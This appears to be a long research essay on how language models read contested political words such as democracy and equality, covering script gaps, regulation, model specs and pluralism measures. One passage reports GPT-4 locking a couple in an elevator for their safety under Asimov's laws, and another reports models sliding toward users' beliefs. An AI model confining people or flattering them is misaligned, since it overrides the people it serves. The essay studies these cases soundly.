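Chinese and English differ in many ways besides the governments behind their newspapers. Comparing the two Chinese scripts removes most of these other differences. People in mainland China and Singapore use simplified characters, while people in Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macau use traditional ones. Software can convert a sentence from one script to the other without changing its words or grammar. Computers store many simplified and traditional characters as different symbols, so a model can associate each script with the places where people use it.

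Ordinary writing in the two scripts differs more than sentences converted from one script to the other, because mainland China and Taiwan use different words for some things. Models may also handle one script better than the other. *Characterizing Bias* (2025) reports that Qwen-1.5 correctly named a spiky yellow fruit as a pineapple in simplified Chinese but called it a papaya in traditional Chinese. Researchers therefore need control questions about uncontroversial subjects.

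Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025), in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, gave seven Western models "Tell me about..." prompts on a range of subjects, ten times each in both scripts. Over 1,100 subjects were politically sensitive or censored in China, and 491 random nouns served as controls. They also trained a classifier to distinguish Baidu Baike from Chinese Wikipedia, the two encyclopedias whose word vectors Yang and Roberts had compared, and used it to judge whether an answer resembled censored text.

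On the sensitive subjects, answers from GPT-4o, two Gemini models and Llama 3.2 resembled censored text significantly more often in simplified Chinese than in traditional Chinese. Llama also showed a significant difference on the random nouns, so censorship may not explain all of its gap. The pattern was reversed in the two Claude models, whose answers that resembled censored text were almost all in traditional Chinese.

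Ahmed and colleagues report evidence of censorship bias in all seven models, but a model only had to meet one of several measures to count. One measure was a significant difference in refusals between simplified and traditional Chinese, in either direction, although most models refused more often in traditional Chinese. Another was how opinionated the answers were. GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku differed between scripts on this measure for sensitive subjects but not for random nouns. Neither model showed that pattern with the classifier. The results support an effect of script in some models, but not a consistent effect across all seven.

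In *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*, Ko (2026), a member of Taiwan's parliament, found a clearer gap on a narrower subject, Taiwan's status. Ko asked models to judge pairs of opposing statements about it. A score of 1 means a model consistently accepted the statements on Taiwan's side and rejected those on China's, and −1 means the reverse. Bolt, a model from the American company NVIDIA, scored 0.58 in traditional Chinese, 0.57 in English and 0.05 in simplified Chinese. When asked whether Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China, it gave "yes" a probability of 0.06 in traditional characters and 0.91 in simplified.

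The model scored at least 0.94 in both scripts on similar statements about Japan, New Zealand and South Korea, so it wasn't simply bad at reading simplified Chinese. Ko also examined 740,000 Chinese web documents and found that the Chinese government's terms appeared 3.7 times as often in simplified text about Taiwan as in traditional text. One would expect this difference if the model learned its answers from such pages.

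The wording of the statements also mattered, but overall much less than the script. When Ko named the state "the Republic of China (Taiwan)" and wrote out the People's Republic of China in full, Bolt's scores rose by only 0.12 to 0.19, and the gap between the scripts narrowed slightly, from 0.53 to 0.49. The effect was much larger on one statement, that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic, where the probability of "yes" in simplified Chinese fell from 0.91 to 0.23. On that statement, the model may have been repeating a familiar sentence about "Taiwan" instead of applying a consistent position.

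The effect of state media could be larger than the gap between answers to simplified and traditional Chinese prompts. In the Llama experiment, scripted news in simplified characters also made answers to traditional Chinese prompts more favourable to China's government. If simplified text influences answers in both scripts, the gap leaves out the part of the effect they share.

Both studies compare descriptions or claims, not conceptions of democracy. A researcher could come closer to measuring which meaning of *minzhu* a model uses by asking it, in both scripts, to define the word and apply it to the same unnamed countries. The researcher would also need human benchmarks from Taiwan and mainland China.

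### Training data or filtering

A gap between scripts or languages can come from post-training as well as pretraining. NVIDIA's documentation for Bolt lists post-training data that the company generated with models from Chinese developers, so Bolt could have learned some of its answers from them. NVIDIA's own tests for unwanted bias covered only English.

Occasionally, an answer's wording suggests where it came from. When Ko asked Bolt in Chinese whether it supported Taiwan's independence, Bolt mostly replied only that NVIDIA researchers had trained it. This reply almost certainly comes from post-training, because ordinary web pages are unlikely to contain it. A definition of democracy rarely contains such a clear clue, so researchers need a more general method.

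Walker and Timoneda (2025), in *Is ChatGPT conservative or liberal?*, tried to separate the effects of training data from those of filtering, by which they mainly mean post-training that discourages offensive or one-sided answers. They compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-4, which OpenAI had filtered much more heavily. They attributed differences between languages that appeared in both models to the training data, and changes in GPT-4 that appeared in every language to filtering.

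They asked each model 500 times per language to complete the sentence "A woman who has an abortion is". Two coders then marked whether each completion supported abortion rights. The table gives the percentages of completions that did, calculated from the published counts.

| Model | Polish | Swedish | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 22 | 29 | 26 |
| GPT-4 | 32 | 43 | 90 |

In both models, Swedish completions supported abortion rights more often than Polish ones, which matches public opinion in the two countries. Support rose in all three languages with GPT-4. Under Walker and Timoneda's rule, the difference between Swedish and Polish comes from the training data, and the general rise comes from filtering.

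This rule has a weakness, because a difference between languages that exists in both models can still come largely from post-training. The gap between English and Polish grew from 4 percentage points to 57 in GPT-4. If filtering caused the rise, it also created most of this gap, perhaps because OpenAI concentrated on English.

Walker and Timoneda write that the rise in support can only come from filtering. This claim is too strong because GPT-4 is also a larger model with newer training data, and either difference could have changed its answers. They also had the models label 377 tweets about economics or health as left-wing or right-wing. GPT-4 chose left-wing labels less often than GPT-3.5 in both Polish and Swedish, so the changes between the two models did not all go in one political direction.

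Their second sentence, "The independence of Catalonia will be", bears more directly on the meaning of democracy, because both sides could accept rule by the people and still disagree about whether "the people" means Spaniards or Catalans. Completions against independence fell from 169 to 84 in Spanish and from 64 to 14 in Catalan. GPT-4 made fewer harsh predictions about independence and wrote more about who should decide. In Spanish, 84 of its 500 answers left the decision to the Spanish government alone, while none of its Catalan answers did.

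### Comparing a base model with its post-trained version

A better test compares the same model before and after post-training. Both versions share the same pretraining, so a difference between them comes from post-training. Neuman called for this comparison. It complements the Llama experiment, which varied the pretraining text and kept the post-training the same.

Suppose a researcher asks two models for definitions of democracy in English and Chinese and counts the percentage that treat competitive elections as necessary. These numbers are invented:

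| Model | Version | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Base | 70 | 40 |
| A | Post-trained | 85 | 55 |
| B | Base | 70 | 68 |
| B | Post-trained | 85 | 50 |

Model A has a 30-point gap between the languages both before and after post-training. It learned this difference in pretraining, and post-training then made electoral definitions more common in both languages. Model B has a gap of 2 points before post-training and 35 afterwards, so post-training created nearly all of it. A researcher who tested only the finished models would see similar gaps and could easily explain them the same way.

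The base and post-trained versions need the same prompts. A base model continues text and often doesn't answer questions, so an unfinished sentence such as "A country is democratic when" works better than a request for a definition. The researcher should try several openings, because a base model may continue one like a school textbook and another like an argument on a forum. Testing the post-trained version with ordinary questions would also help, since the way it continues an unfinished sentence may differ from the answers users see.

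The comparison separates the effects of pretraining and post-training less clearly when developers mix questions and model answers into the last part of pretraining, because the base version may already have learned some of what post-training usually teaches. Post-training may also hide an earlier conception without removing it. For example, a post-trained model might give electoral definitions in ordinary conversation but return to its base version's definitions when continuing a Chinese newspaper article.

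No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared base and post-trained versions of a model on the meaning of democracy, freedom or justice. Walker and Timoneda's comparison comes closest, but it used two different models and measured positions on policy. Meta has published both versions of Llama 3.1, so a first comparison would not require training a new model.

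## Checking the written rules a model is trained to follow

Comparing a model before and after post-training can show that post-training changed its reading of "democracy", but not which instruction changed it. Some of the instructions are public. Governments regulate what models may write, companies publish documents on how their models should behave, and both use contested words. A researcher can read such a document in three steps:

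1. List its contested words, including stand-ins such as "neutral" and "fair".
2. Look for anything that gives each word content, such as a definition, a list of banned acts, worked examples or a test the model has to pass.
3. Where there is nothing, give the model cases on which rival conceptions disagree and see how it fills the gap.

The second step matters because an undefined word can still have a fairly exact meaning in practice if inspectors test for it.

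### China's core socialist values

The Chinese Communist Party's official list of twelve core socialist values includes democracy as one of the goals for the nation, and freedom, equality, justice and the rule of law as the goals for society. Each value is written in just two Chinese characters, so the list has no room for definitions. Party doctrine sets out a conception of democracy elsewhere, called "whole-process people's democracy".

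In April 2023 China's internet regulator proposed that AI-generated content should "embody" core socialist values, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *China seeks to regulate AI technology, demands content reflect core socialist values* (2023). The final measures, issued that July, apply the duty to providing and using a service. Sidley's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) translates the new verb as "adhere to". The same clause then lists prohibitions, starting with inciting people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system. The measures cover services for the public in mainland China. They exempt companies and universities that develop models without offering them to that public, according to the translation in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*.

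A national standard in force since November 2025 turns the values into something inspectors can test. An appendix to the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) lists eight kinds of content that violate them:

- incitement to subvert state power and overthrow the socialist system;
- harm to national security, national interests or the national image;
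- separatism, or undermining national unity and social stability;
- terrorism or extremism;
- ethnic hatred;
- violence, obscenity or pornography;
- false and harmful information;
- anything else that laws and regulations prohibit.

Democracy, freedom and justice don't appear in these rules. A model could apparently define democracy as competitive elections without breaking any of the rules, provided it didn't apply the definition to China. A separate list of nine kinds of discrimination, including by ethnicity, belief, gender and occupation, gives equality a little more content. But the list doesn't settle whether extra help for a disadvantaged group counts as discrimination, which is the main dispute between advocates of formal and substantive equality.

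Providers must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, with at least 50 questions on each of the eight kinds of content above. Testers draw at least 1,000 questions, and 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks. If a bank of 2,000 has only the minimum of 400 questions on core values, a sample of 1,000 will include about 200 of them. A model could fail half of those and still pass if all its other answers were free of the risks.

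The refusal tests probably have more effect on the meaning of democracy a model uses. Providers need one bank of at least 500 questions the model must refuse and another of at least 500 it must answer. Testers draw at least 300 questions from each bank. If they draw exactly 300, the model must refuse at least 285 from the first bank and no more than 15 from the second. The second bank must include questions about China's system, image and history, so a developer can't pass by making the model refuse everything about Chinese politics.

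If a provider's second bank includes "Is China a democracy?", a refusal counts against the model, and a blunt "no" might count as harming the national image. The easiest answer that avoids both is the official account of Chinese democracy. The standard could therefore push a model towards the official conception without defining democracy. This is an inference from the rules, not an observed effect, but it would help explain why DeepSeek V4 Pro described China's system in the official terms even in English. DeepSeek is one of the companies that helped draft the standard.

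The standard also covers training text. A provider may not collect data from a source if more than 5% of a sample from it is "illegal and unhealthy", a category that includes the eight kinds of content above. A website critical of the Party could therefore be excluded entirely, and the model would also lose the site's ordinary uses of *minzhu*. It is hard to know how strictly officials apply this rule, and the introduction to the English translation says it is unclear whether the stricter measures can be enforced, given the fierce competition between Chinese AI companies.

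### Neutrality in American contracts

The US government has no comparable list of values for models, but it sets conditions on the models it buys. A July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), tells agencies to buy only language models developed according to two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The order defines "agency", "agency head", "LLM" and "national security system", but not "neutral", "ideological" or "partisan".

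The order gives these words meaning mostly through the one dogma it names as an example, diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). It describes DEI as including the distortion of facts about race or sex, discrimination based on race or sex, and concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism.

That description favours the formal side of the dispute about equality. People who favour substantive equality often argue that institutions can disadvantage a group even when nobody in them intends to, which is commonly called "systemic racism". The order describes this concept as part of an ideology but names no concept from the formal side, such as colour-blindness. A developer who trains a model to explain equality as identical treatment therefore seems safer under the order than one who trains it to look for systemic causes.

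The order allows a model to express ideological judgments that a user asks for or can readily see. Vendors can comply by disclosing documents such as the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation).

A model that ignored group differences wouldn't comply with the order either. When Wang, Phan and colleagues told models to be unbiased, some models denied that women were overrepresented in an occupation where they were. That answer would break the truth-seeking principle. The order seems to call for a model that reports differences between groups accurately but doesn't treat people differently because of them. Many people hold that conception of equality, but it is itself one of the competing conceptions, so it isn't neutral between them.

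The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told agencies in December 2025 how to apply the order. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) repeats the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI", so it gives no example of "ideological dogmas". Agencies must request an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model, guidance for users and a way to report biased answers. They may also request the results of bias tests, such as paired prompts on political topics, and details of any changes the developer made to comply with a foreign government's rules. An agency could use that last request to ask whether a model was trained in core socialist values. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

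Paired prompts test even-handedness well, but they are a poor way to find out what a model means by a word like "democracy". A model might write equally strong essays for and against requiring voters to show identification, and assume in both that democracy means fair elections. To find out what a model means by "equality" by default, a tester could describe a scholarship open only to women and ask, without suggesting a side, whether the scholarship treats applicants equally.

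Hickok (2026) criticises the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves. The General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, has since drafted a contract clause that would make contractors ensure that models are "developed and monitored in accordance" with the principles (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*). EPIC, a privacy group, objects that the draft also lets the government judge compliance by its own benchmarks while leaving neutrality undefined. If officials wrote such a benchmark, its marking scheme would in practice define "neutral", much as China's question banks define the core values.

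CGP (2026), a contractors' association, objects on practical grounds that most contractors only use or build on someone else's model, so they generally can't guarantee its neutrality.

### The companies' own documents

In 2023 Anthropic published a list of principles for its Claude models, some of them drawn from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. One is to choose the response that "most supports and encourages freedom, equality, and a sense of ..." (quoted in He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025, *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*). In this kind of training, a program picks a principle at random, and a model uses it to criticise and revise a draft answer. Later, a model compares pairs of answers under a randomly chosen principle, and its preferences become the training signal. When the principle is the one quoted here, the model's judgement determines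 which answer counts as supporting the "freedom" in Anthropic's wording.

A one-line principle about freedom and equality can omit detail found in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Article 21, for instance, bases government on the will of the people and requires periodic and genuine elections.

Principles collected from the public can also conflict. In an experiment with the Collective Intelligence Project, Anthropic had about 1,000 American adults propose rules and vote on them. He et al. note that one proposed rule was that AI should accept people of all races, religions and sexual orientations, while another was that AI should not be trained on the principles of DEI. Anthropic had to filter out some of the contradictions, and others remained.

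The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 relies more on explanation and judgement than on a list of rules. Words such as "good" and "ethical" have their ordinary meaning in it unless otherwise specified. This works less well for contested words, because people disagree about their ordinary meaning. The discussion of legitimate power is more specific and includes a test of whether elections, courts and a free press can hold the powerful to account. This test is close to a liberal and electoral conception of democracy, though the passage doesn't set out to define democracy.

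OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (OpenAI, October 2026) reorganises it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Democracy, freedom and justice are not on the list, though human agency is the closest to freedom. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. That is closer to positive liberty than to negative liberty, which would only require the model not to interfere with people.

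The Spec also addresses the danger that Berlin saw in positive liberty. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model may point out something the user might care about on reflection, but it shouldn't treat its own prediction as the user's decision. This guidance on personal choice is fairly detailed, but it doesn't settle whether a journalist with a lenient censor is free.

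*Our approach to the Model Spec*, which OpenAI published before the reorganisation, gives a reason for leaving such questions open. OpenAI doesn't want models to pursue the benefit of humanity on their own initiative, because the company would then be ruling on morality very broadly. Developers and users can specify what a word like "justice" means, within the limits OpenAI sets, but the model still needs a default meaning when nobody does.

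One of the new defaults is to follow relevant social norms, which might make that reading depend on where the user appears to be. Wang and Suresh found that models often answered as if Chinese rules applied when a prompt was in Chinese. If the prompt's language also affected which norms a model followed, the model might explain freedom differently to two people who asked the same question in different languages.

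Examples could clarify what an undefined value means, but only if they are hard enough. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. An example about ballot stuffing has the same weakness, because almost every conception of democracy condemns the practice.

A document can also determine how a model treats people's freedom without using the word "freedom". He and colleagues gave GPT-4 Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm, and told it that it was operating an elevator during a lockdown for a deadly outbreak. A couple who seemed unaware of the lockdown insisted on going to the lobby. GPT-4 locked them in to keep them safe, then released them when it judged that confinement had become the greater harm. Researchers should therefore also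 check rules about harm and safety, which can limit freedom as much as rules that mention it.

### Five models, one set of rules

He and colleagues also tested whether different models read a written rule the same way. They rephrased 56 of Anthropic's principles as requirements. For example, "choose the response that most supports" freedom became "your response must support" it. Five open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families then judged whether answers in real chatbot conversations complied with the rules. The models applied all 56 rules to 1,000 conversations and the five most disputed rules to 5,000.

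For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two of those rules, this happened in more than 85% of conversations. One requires a response to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", and the other requires it to clearly recognise a right to universal equality, fair treatment and protection against discrimination.

The 85% figure is easy to misread because a conversation counts even if only one model out of five dissents. Suppose disagreement occurred in exactly 85% of conversations and every verdict was either yes or no. Two models picked at random would still agree 66% of the time if all the splits were 4–1, but only 49% of the time if they were all 3–2, about as often as two coin tosses match. He and colleagues therefore also used entropy, from which the effective number of conceptions is calculated, because it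 counts a 3–2 split as more disagreement than a 4–1 split.

Much of the disagreement may be about how to judge a response when a rule is irrelevant, rather than about what equality means. Most of the conversations presumably had nothing to do with discrimination. Two models with the same conception of equality could still disagree about whether a correct spreadsheet formula complies. One could pass it because it discriminates against nobody, and the other could fail it because it doesn't "clearly recognize" a right to equality. Four of the five most disputed rules require a response to recognise, demonstrate or indicate something, which fits this explanation. A better test would use only conversations where equality is relevant.

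The most useful part of the study for measuring meaning is its test of how each model reads a rule by default. The researchers asked the models to apply each rule narrowly, by its text, and then broadly, by its purpose. They kept the conversations where the two instructions led to opposite verdicts, and checked which verdict the model gave with no instruction. All five models tended to read rules broadly, but this varied by rule. On the rule about supporting "life, liberty, and personal security", the broad reading dominated entirely. On a rule against offending non-western traditions, most models read narrowly.

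The same method would show which conception of equality a model uses. A researcher could ask the model to apply the equality rule to 500 hiring decisions, first as formal equality and then as substantive equality. If the verdicts differ in 120 cases, and the model's verdict when it isn't told which conception to use matches the formal one in 90 of them, the model defaults to formal equality in 75% of the cases where the two conceptions lead to different verdicts.

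He and colleagues tested two remedies, both borrowed from law. The first gave all five models the same interpretive strategy, chosen from 12 based on the principles judges use. On the five most disputed rules, models with no strategy disagreed the most or nearly the most, but only a few of the strategies helped with the rule on humanity's benefit. In the second remedy, a program reworded the rule to reduce disagreement among 12 interpreters, which one Qwen model simulated using a different strategy for each. The researchers report that both remedies made verdicts significantly more consistent.

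Neither remedy is designed to find the best meaning of a word. Rewriting "equality" as either "the same treatment for everyone, whatever their group" or "extra help for any group that is behind" would probably remove most disagreement about a scholarship for women. The two rules lead to opposite verdicts, but a program that only minimises disagreement has no basis for choosing between them.

### Noise or legitimate disagreement

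He and colleagues treat this kind of disagreement mainly as a fault to reduce. They accept that a vague rule can be a sensible compromise, because nobody can foresee every case. But courts have appeals, precedents and public reasons that limit how judges interpret the law, and the training process has nothing equivalent. A model trained on inconsistent verdicts may therefore behave unpredictably.

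Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, interpret the same results differently. They see the split over humanity's benefit as a sign that reasonable people hold several defensible moral positions, and that the rule leaves the choice to the model. On this view, unanimous verdicts might be worse, since they would hide that anyone had made a choice. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite the figure as disagreement about what counts as humanity's benefit, but the study measured something less specific, whether an ordinary chatbot answer satisfied the rule. The figure therefore supports their view less than it appears to.

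Repeating the test could show which reading fits a particular rule, which the rate of disagreement in a single round can't do. Suppose a researcher words a question about the women's scholarship in 20 ways. If one model calls the scholarship unfair 19 times and another only twice, they disagree consistently and may use different conceptions. If both call it unfair about ten times, the disagreement is mostly noise and can be removed without losing anything of value.

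Consistent disagreement still wouldn't prove that both readings are reasonable, because one model could be making the same mistake every time. The researcher would also need to check whether people defend each reading, as they clearly do for formal and substantive equality.

### Whether the rules change the meaning

A rule might change which meaning of a word a model uses, or only which topics it refuses to discuss and how politely it answers. No published study appears to have trained a model with and without such a rule and then tested which meanings of democracy, freedom or justice it uses. The closest evidence is on the word "unbiased", but researchers put that word in the prompt instead of training the model on it.

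The evidence from Chinese models is mixed. DeepSeek's website used a filter to delete answers on sensitive subjects, which changed what users saw without changing the model's answers. DeepSeek V4 Pro itself produced the official term for Chinese democracy, but training meant to satisfy the rules is only one possible reason.

A direct test would be to train an open model on a rule such as "uphold democracy" and compare it with the original. These invented results show three possible effects of the training.

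| Question | Original | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses questions about China's political system | 3% | 40% | 4% | 4% |
| Calls China a democracy, when it answers | 25% | 26% | 80% | 80% |
| Calls an unnamed one-party state with good clinics a democracy | 20% | 21% | 22% | 65% |

Version A has learned to avoid the subject but still interprets the word as it did before. Version B has learned a claim about China. Only Version C applies a different standard to countries in general. The second row should include only questions that all the versions answered, because a model that refuses more often may answer only the easier ones.

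The researcher could then train two more copies on the same rule, with democracy defined for one as requiring competitive elections and for the other as requiring consultation and good public services. If the two copies judged unnamed countries differently, a developer could change a model's default reading of the word by defining it. If they judged the countries the same way, readers of the document could learn from the definition what the developer intended, but it would not have changed how the model used the word.

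## Judging what a model should do with a contested word

A finding about which meaning a model uses becomes a criticism only when someone says what the model should have done instead. Suppose a model uses an electoral meaning of "democracy" in 90% of its test answers. An electoral democrat might call that accurate, a participatory democrat narrow, and a Chinese official biased.

There are four main standards. A model could state and defend one definition, present the main rival conceptions, follow the usage of the user's community, or work out which meaning the user has in mind and ask when it is unclear.

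The standards lead to different answers to the same prompt. Suppose a user asks, "Is this electoral reform democratic?" about a plan for a parliament of 100 seats. General elections would fill 80 seats, and associations of farmers, factory workers and women would fill the other 20.

| Standard | An answer that meets it |
|---|---|
| One defended definition | No. In a democracy citizens can vote out their rulers, who would otherwise judge their own performance, and this plan puts a fifth of parliament beyond voters' reach. |
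| Main rival conceptions | It weakens electoral democracy, but could help egalitarian or participatory democracy by bringing in people whom elections leave out. |
| The community's usage | Many people in your country would call it democratic, because they use the word for treating groups evenly. |
| Ask or infer | Are you asking whether voters lose control, or whether more groups get a say? |

### One defended definition

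To pass, an answer has to state its definition, give a reason for it and apply it consistently. A researcher can check consistency by changing details that shouldn't matter, such as the country's name or the prompt language. If the model calls the plan undemocratic in an unnamed country, it should also call it undemocratic in France and Vietnam. The researcher could require verdicts to fit the stated definition in at least 95 of 100 cases.

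This works well for a journalist who needs an answer she can check, because she can see the premise and reject it. V-Dem similarly publishes its definition and then scores every country by it. The answer is less useful to a member of the women's association who supports the plan because elections have never put a woman in parliament, since its criterion leaves out that reason.

Consistency also doesn't show that the definition is good. A model that applied the Chinese Communist Party's definition to every country would pass that part of the test, so people still have to judge the reasons.

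### The main rival conceptions

Research on pluralistic alignment tries to make models reflect disagreement among people instead of averaging it away. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, reviewed 70 works in and around this field. They call the goal of covering the range of views that people support "Overton pluralism", after the Overton window, the range of opinions acceptable in public debate. They give two measures:

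coverage = conceptions in both the answer and the reference list / conceptions in the list

validity = conceptions in both the answer and the reference list / conceptions in the answer

Suppose the list contains the five conceptions that V-Dem measures, plus guardianship, and an answer presents three of these six and a fourth that nobody holds. Its coverage is 3/6, or 0.50, and its validity is 3/4, or 0.75. Scoring coverage alone would not penalize a model for inventing conceptions. This is a real risk, since *PERSPECTRA* (2026), a test built from debates on the websites Kialo and Reddit, found that models overestimate the number of viewpoints.

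In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) let people judge whether an answer covered their view. They recruited 1,208 Americans, who each wrote their opinions on three of 60 questions, voted on other people's statements and rated eight models' answers. The researchers used the votes to group people by viewpoint, and counted a viewpoint as covered if its holders rated the answer at least 4 out of 5 on average for representing them. Each model covered 35% to 41% of viewpoints on average. For 31% of viewpoints, none of the eight models gave an answer that covered them.

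These models are now old. A low rating also doesn't always mean an answer left a view out, because someone may feel poorly represented by an answer that contains one accurate sentence about their view and five about other views. The questions concerned opinions on issues such as gun control, not the meanings of words.

Researchers who use this standard should examine the content of each answer as well as compare answers. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2025) found that after alignment training, a model tends to put into one longer answer the information that a base model would spread over several. So a model that gives nearly the same answer 100 times may pass if that answer presents several conceptions.

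People seem to accept such answers even on issues that divide them. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines a neutral answer as one that wins as much approval as possible from opposing sides while keeping their approval equal. The researchers asked 7,434 Americans to rate answers on 20 issues, including abortion and immigration. Some were five models' default answers. For others, they told GPT-5.4 to argue for one side or to write a short paragraph for each side.

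The two-sided answers most often came closest to equal approval from both sides, with an average gap of less than 5%. Their approval was less than 10% lower than that of answers that took the participant's side. The default answers of GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama got more approval from liberals on average, but Grok's did not.

This is good evidence that balance reduces approval only slightly, at least in the United States. But approval doesn't measure accuracy. The researchers also chose issues with two large, recognised sides, so the study can't show whether people would accept a paragraph defending a conception they regard as propaganda.

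A model that covers many views may not look neutral. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared their coverage scores with an earlier study of perceived political slant and found that models with better coverage tended to seem more slanted (correlation −0.41). The comparison included only seven models, so this could easily be chance. Coverage and perceived neutrality are still different properties, since a bland centrist answer can seem neutral while representing hardly anyone.

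A student writing an essay on the reform would probably gain most from an answer that presents the rival meanings, while a voter short of time before the polls close might prefer a verdict. Kirsten and colleagues accept that models shouldn't always maximise diversity, because a standard answer is often useful. They say the minimum acceptable coverage depends on the context, so a researcher should set it before testing.

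### The usage of the user's community

A model that follows a community's usage should give answers closer to that community's own. Wu and Bodhwani warn that a change in the answers isn't enough, and propose this measure:

improvement = D(P₀, P_H) − D(P_g, P_H)

P₀ is the model's distribution of answers without information about the group, and P_g is its distribution with that information. P_H is the distribution of people's answers, and D is a measure of the distance between two distributions. For yes-or-no answers, D can be the difference in the percentage of "yes" answers.

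Suppose 60% of people in a community call the reform democratic. The model says "yes" 20% of the time by default and 90% of the time when told where the user lives. Its answers have moved by 70 points, but the gap between the model and the community has fallen only from 40 points to 30, because the model now exaggerates how many people call the reform democratic instead of understating it.

An average can also hide errors. If 80% of townspeople and 20% of villagers call the reform democratic, and the groups are the same size, the average is 50%. A model that reversed the two groups' answers would match the average but misrepresent both groups.

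A model that follows local usage helps an aid worker who wants to know how villagers will understand a speech about *demokaraasi*. It is less useful to a villager who disagrees with the neighbours and wants to know whether anyone has defended a different view. The majority's usage may also come partly from a state that controls the schools and newspapers.

If the model treats the user's own opinion as the local usage, it may simply agree with the user. In *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026) found that models covered fewer viewpoints once a user revealed a belief. The data came from about 1,200 discussions on Reddit, whose users are disproportionately male. During peer review, the researchers agreed to describe their results as specific to that site.

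A model that agrees with everyone produces a wide variety of answers, so a developer who looks at all users together could miss this problem. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) found a similar gap in a small study of two models, which adapted readily to users' positions but did poorly at raising value conflicts and working through them.

### Asking or inferring

To test whether a model asks for clarification at the right times, a researcher needs prompts that call for different responses. If the user is writing about Rawls's theory of justice, the model should take "just" to mean just by that theory. If the user asks whether ballot stuffing is democratic, the model should say no. If the user asks about the plan for 20 unelected seats and nothing in the conversation shows what they care about, the model should ask. The researcher can then count unnecessary questions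 and unwarranted guesses separately.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a content-moderation system that applies several paraphrases of a policy to each case and sends the case to people if the verdicts conflict. A model could similarly judge the reform under each main conception, answer if the verdicts agree and ask the user if they don't.

A short question about which conception of democracy the user means can save an expert from reading about five irrelevant ones. But someone who has never heard of egalitarian democracy can't choose it from memory, so the question has to describe the options in ordinary words. Asking also doesn't work when a company uses a model to label 10,000 documents overnight, because nobody is there to reply. The company should then choose a definition beforehand.

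### Ambiguity collapse

An answer can also meet none of these standards. For example, a model might say the reform is undemocratic without defining the term, mentioning another reading or considering what the user meant. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call this kind of failure ambiguity collapse. The model settles on one of a word's several legitimate interpretations, bypassing the ways people normally argue about the meaning and justify their choice.

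People and institutions also choose meanings all the time. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give three reasons for treating a model's choice differently:

- Very large numbers of people consult the same system, so any tendency in its choices has wide effects.
- People may treat a friend's answer as something to think about or dispute, but a model's polished answer as final.
- A court or a medical body usually has named authors, published reasons and a way to appeal, which a model's answer usually lacks.

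The second reason is the most speculative, and they state it cautiously. The first would also apply to a popular dictionary, although a dictionary normally lists several senses. The third is strongest for public decisions and matters less in private conversation, where people can't formally appeal a friend's opinion either.

Displaced interpretive authority is the most direct of the risks they list. The power to settle a meaning moves from people who must answer for their choice to the companies that design and deploy models. In an American insurance case that depended on whether installing an in-ground trampoline was "landscaping", a judge asked a language model about the word's ordinary meaning. The model answered yes to some prompts and no to others. A judge who chose between those meanings would have to give reasons that a higher court could examine.

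Normative smuggling means replacing the user's values with the model's and presenting the result as neutral. An answer that calls the reform undemocratic "because fewer members are elected" does this if it treats its electoral definition of democracy as fact. Stating and defending that definition would make the value judgment visible, even if the verdict stayed the same.

There are two other risks, and reducing one can increase the other. The first is monoculture, in which many models give a word the same meaning and other meanings gradually disappear from use. The second is a loss of shared meaning, in which models give the word different meanings for different users, who then think they agree because they use the same word. The risk of monoculture would grow if every developer adopted one definition of democracy. If every model instead followed local usage, two negotiators could each ask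 whether the reform was democratic, both hear "yes", and discover only after signing an agreement that they had meant different things.

Vagueness can also be useful. Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that a slogan such as "we are the 99%" unites people with different complaints because it leaves the details open. A model that gave a movement's demand for "justice" one exact meaning could divide the movement's supporters. But supporters who want incompatible laws will have to face the disagreement eventually, and a clear account of it might help.

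The paper is conceptual and doesn't measure how often these harms occur. It cites the study by Wright and colleagues as evidence that rarer readings of "democracy" disappear, but that study counted claims, not conceptions. Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that models must often choose one meaning to be useful, and that doing so is a problem only if it causes one of the harms they describe. A researcher therefore can't count every answer that uses a single definition as a failure. To look for harm, a researcher could show some people only a verdict on the reform and others a verdict with its definition, then ask both groups a week later whether reasonable people could disagree.

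### Whether authoritarian uses deserve equal standing

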